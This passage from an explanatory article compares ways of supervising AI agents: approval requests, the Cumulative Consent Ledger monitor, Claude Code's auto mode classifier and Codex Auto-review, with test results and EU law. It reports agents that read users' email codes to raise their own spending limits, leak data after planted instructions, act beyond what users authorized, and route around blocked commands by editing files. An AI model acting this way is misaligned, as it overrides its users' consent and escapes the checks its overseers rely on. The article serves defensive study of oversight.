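| Hardware wallet with a key that cannot leave it | Yes, with a purpose-built app | The wallet displays the action and can prove where its key came from |

In the paper's tests with a cryptocurrency wallet, some agents with access to their users' email read the approval codes there and raised their own spending limits.

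Countersign also covers users who want to let the agent approve requests for them, perhaps because they are tired of answering. The key cannot leave the phone, and each approval requires a biometric check. An employer could therefore prove that a person approved a payment, but not that the person read the request.

The prototype depends on the phone's operating system to display the right message. Android once had a feature, Protected Confirmation, in which a secure part of the phone drew the request and signed what it displayed, but Google withdrew it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. On iPhones, the service also cannot check whether someone has modified the operating system.

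### A truthful request can still be misunderstood

None of the evaluations of these four designs included human participants. Weng, Irshad and colleagues, and Kodathala and colleagues leave such studies to future work. Breckenridge and colleagues say that whether people read and understand requests is outside their paper's scope.

Research on banking suggests that users may approve an altered action even when the request shows it accurately. Some banks send customers a text message with the payment details and a code, which the customer enters to confirm the payment. Even if malware has changed the account number on the computer, the message shows the number the bank received. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports an experiment with this system. Attacks that changed half the digits of the account number succeeded 21% of the time because users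 did not notice, and attacks that changed only one of the eight digits succeeded 61% of the time.

The messages in that experiment were truthful and arrived on a separate device. Customers who use such a system also type the account number themselves, so they have the right number to compare with the message. The bookkeeper has never seen Norwood Print's account number, and an agent's approval request may contain much more than one number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 80 volunteers in which adding exact details to the request reduced approvals of unsafe actions only modestly, from 55.0% to 43.3%.

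An attacker can also keep sending requests until the user makes a mistake. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that flooded its user with approval requests. ASU allows only one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, yet the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 100% when the limits were off. These limits leave an attacker three chances, and if a user wrongly approves one bad request in five, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The simulation's error rates were assumptions, so its percentages do not predict how real people would behave, but any user who sometimes makes mistakes is more likely to make one as requests accumulate.

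Software can take over some of the comparisons that people do badly. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that customers use a phone to photograph the payment on their computer screen, so that the phone could compare it with the bank's message. With 2010 technology, the phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. For an agent, comparing a request with past activity is often more useful. ASU's card shows when a recipient is new, so a bookkeeper who had paid Norwood Print before would learn that this account had never received money from the firm. The same notice would appear if the supplier really had changed banks, so the bookkeeper would have to call Norwood Print, on a number that did not come from the email, to find out whether the change was real.

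## Should people be asked less often, or replaced by an automated check?

An accurate approval request protects people only if they read it, and how carefully they read seems to depend on how often the software asks. A developer can have the agent ask about every action, ask only about actions with serious consequences, or let an automated check decide, with the person as a fallback.

Asking about every action gives the person a chance to stop any of them. Someone who studied each request might do better than today's software, and Anthropic concedes that replacing such a person with auto mode, its automated check, is "arguably a regression". But the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and people who tire of requests often turn them off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports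 that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users of the coding agent Codex had allowed every command that begins with "python" to run without a request.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Asking only about consequential actions requires software that can recognize them. A large payment is easy to recognize, but the consequences of other actions depend on what the agent did earlier. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would violate the user's instruction to share only totals.

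Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. Trusted rendering of the last step would not reveal the failure, because even an exact description would show an approved recipient and an ordinary file. A full log would contain the missing fact, but the user would have to find it and connect it to the pending action.

The researchers' alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, makes that connection for the user. Its approval request quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect: the agent made the attachment from raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor. The user can open the log entries that support this statement but must still judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

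The statement comes from a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's own account of them. The monitor also tracks the sources of each file. If the agent writes a file *z* using the files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor records

L(*z*) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

where L is a file's ancestry. The new file inherits the ancestry of every file that went into it, even if the agent copied only a harmless total. This can overstate what a file contains, but the monitor won't lose track of the raw rows when the agent copies them under a new name. The monitor classes an action as unknown if its records are incomplete, as a violation if the combined effect breaks the user's restriction, and otherwise as allowed.

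### Did the ledger improve people's decisions?

Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four designs, with 20 people per design, and answered 12 approval requests. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
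| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The ledger and the log contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of how the facts were arranged. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The arrangement may therefore have made no difference. When a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

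The volunteers also took twice as long to answer with the ledger as with a short description. At 33.2 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, so the design suits software that seldom asks. People who rarely see dangerous requests may miss more of them than the volunteers did.

The monitor did well without human help. Hossain and colleagues had it block every action it classed as a violation or as unknown. In 120 runs with an attack, an agent based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B carried out the forbidden action 52 times without the block and six times with it. The agent completed almost as many harmless tasks with the block (100 of 120) as without it (104). A second small model gave similar results.

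Those results depended on complete records. When the monitor could observe only some of the agent's activity, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69, and blocking unknown actions reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to the person and pointing out the missing evidence. The monitor also needs a restriction to enforce. If a bookkeeper says only "pay the Norwood Print invoice", a payment to a false account number violates no stated restriction.

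### How does auto mode decide?

Claude Code's auto mode goes further and lets a second model, called the classifier, make most decisions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent can read files, edit most files in the project, and take actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, all without review. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools.

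The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Leaving out the explanations prevents a corrupted agent from using them to get an action approved. Leaving out tool output keeps hostile web pages and files away from the classifier, but it then can't tell whether the agent found a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

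The classifier has a fast first stage that leans toward blocking and a second stage that reasons about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff, adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

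The classifier is supposed to check whether the user authorized an action, a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), and the agent tries to delete branches from a shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the local copies. The user can authorize many blocked actions in conversation, but must name the specific action and what it affects.

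When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval requests again. Some decisions always go to the user, such as those reserved by the user's rules and calls to MCP tools marked as needing the user's participation.

### From research preview to default

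Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. Willison (2026) dates the launch to March 24, 2026, in a post with the same title. On August 14, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Claude Code's terminal and Visual Studio Code versions now start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting or an organization's configuration prevents it.

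Approval requests used to be the normal way to supervise Claude Code, but users must now opt in to them. Anthropic based the change partly on the experiment with 1,053 testers and partly on evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. It had a model grade each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

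This supports auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Many of them had also written broad rules that let commands run without approval, so some of the harm may have come from actions that nobody reviewed.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common per session in auto mode, because 3 × 2.4% is 7.2%. A random sample of all sessions would make the comparison more convincing.

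### Tests with simulated attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks Anthropic had seen, but the classifier also improved on attacks Apollo had kept back. Of those, it caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and failed to catch about 2% of the ones it had caught before.

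Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because even without it, the attacks had an average success rate of only 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from an independent stress test in April. Claude Code worked on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the instructions left open which systems the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the risky ones.

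| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff sessions | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Risky actions after ambiguous instructions | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier judged | Risky actions after ambiguous instructions | 70.3% |

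Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads. Their tasks concentrated on the hardest cases to judge, so their figure is not an estimate for everyday work. Apollo's attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes and may have been easier to recognize as dangerous. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

The stress test's finding about file edits still applies. Of the agent's 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Anthropic lets such edits through because users can review and reverse them later, and its current documentation still exempts most of them. Making the classifier stricter would not by itself solve the rest of the problem, because it also blocked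 31.9% of the harmless actions it judged.

### Can a check see what a command will do?

A classifier that reads only the text of a command, like a person who does the same, can't always tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command meant to delete old build files and rebuild a program. Each project defines its own cleaning step, so the same command deletes only the build files in one project and deletes the source code in another.

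The researchers tested this with 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The agent and classifier model came from companies other than Anthropic, so the figure reflects auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

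Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment before deciding whether to allow it. It then gives a model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the command. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code cut the harm rate from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins.

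This works for commands whose effects the software can undo. It would not help with the 1,840-euro payment, because nobody can try out a bank transfer and then reverse it. Wu and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to Caper, such as by delaying the harm until after the trial run. Willison describes a related case, in which a software package's routine-looking setup instructions start a program that steals data, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

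### OpenAI's automatic review

OpenAI released a comparable feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit project files and run commands but has no network access by default. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this changes who reviews the request but gives the agent no new permissions.

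| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Most actions except reading files and editing the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and tool output |
| After repeated blocks | The user gets approval requests again | The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

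The Codex reviewer has more context, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written and explanations from an agent that may be corrupted. After a denial, a user can approve that exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests. The reviewer's 99% approval rate is higher than the 97% that Anthropic reports for its users, and is equally uninformative on its own.

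In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's wishes and 99.3% of three kinds of prompt injection attack. The second figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were added, though OpenAI considers most of those misses not serious. In the Trajectory Labs test, an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Restricting and reviewing the agent therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the feature.

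OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its red teams misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the reviewer does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues note that most of the harms in their tests would not have reached the reviewer.

### What does an automated check leave open?

Both companies' checks evaluate the agent's actions. They have much less influence on what a person does after reading the agent's output, such as phoning the number in Gemini's false security warning. If the agent tells a bookkeeper that Norwood Print has changed banks, the bookkeeper might log in to the bank's website and make the payment there. Even a classifier that evaluates the agent's commands accurately would not detect that payment.

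The same is true of a link the user opens in a browser, a server's form the user fills in, and advice to buy a product or install a program.

Auto mode separately scans text from web pages, files and tools, and warns the agent about planted instructions. The scan could help with a hidden command in an email, but not with an ordinary false account number.

Relying on the user's messages as evidence of consent also requires that the messages really come from the user. MCP lets interactive panels add messages in the user's role. A host application with an automated check would need to keep those messages separate from what the user typed, or a server's text could count as the user's authorization.

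A visible check might also make people less careful about what it does not cover. In HAT-Lab, participants who missed an attack often trusted AI more after seeing warnings. Users who know that software reviews the agent's actions may similarly assume the software also checks the agent's summaries, but no published study has tested this.

### Plans and high-stakes changes

People are most useful where the decision depends on something only they know. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, a question the user could have settled immediately.

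Plans are a good place to ask for approval, because they come at the start of a task and describe its purpose and scope. Users also reject plans far more often than requests to approve single actions. Claude Code lets a user approve a plan and then continue in auto mode, where a classifier checks the individual steps.

But a plan cannot cover what the agent has not yet read. The bookkeeper might approve a sensible plan to find and pay the Norwood Print invoice before the agent opens the email with the false account number. High-stakes actions therefore need their own approval once the details are known. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves, and its documentation warns against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

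The firm could let software approve searches and drafts but require the bookkeeper to phone the supplier before approving any payment to a new account. If four of 100 payments went to new accounts and each call took five minutes, the calls would take 20 minutes. Reading all 100 requests could easily take longer and would not expose a false account number that matched the one in the email. This policy works only if the software reliably identifies new accounts and the bookkeeper makes the calls.

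### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, through measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency toward automation bias.

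Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action, so it leaves room for automated checks as long as people can still intervene. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

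These rules do not apply yet. The original Act would have applied in full by August 2, 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its provisions for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Most high-risk systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design.

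The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Approval fatigue supports that criticism because it depends heavily on how many requests an employer expects staff to answer and how quickly. Making people aware of the problem may do little by itself, since few HAT-Lab participants noticed an attack when their only warning was a notice at the start.
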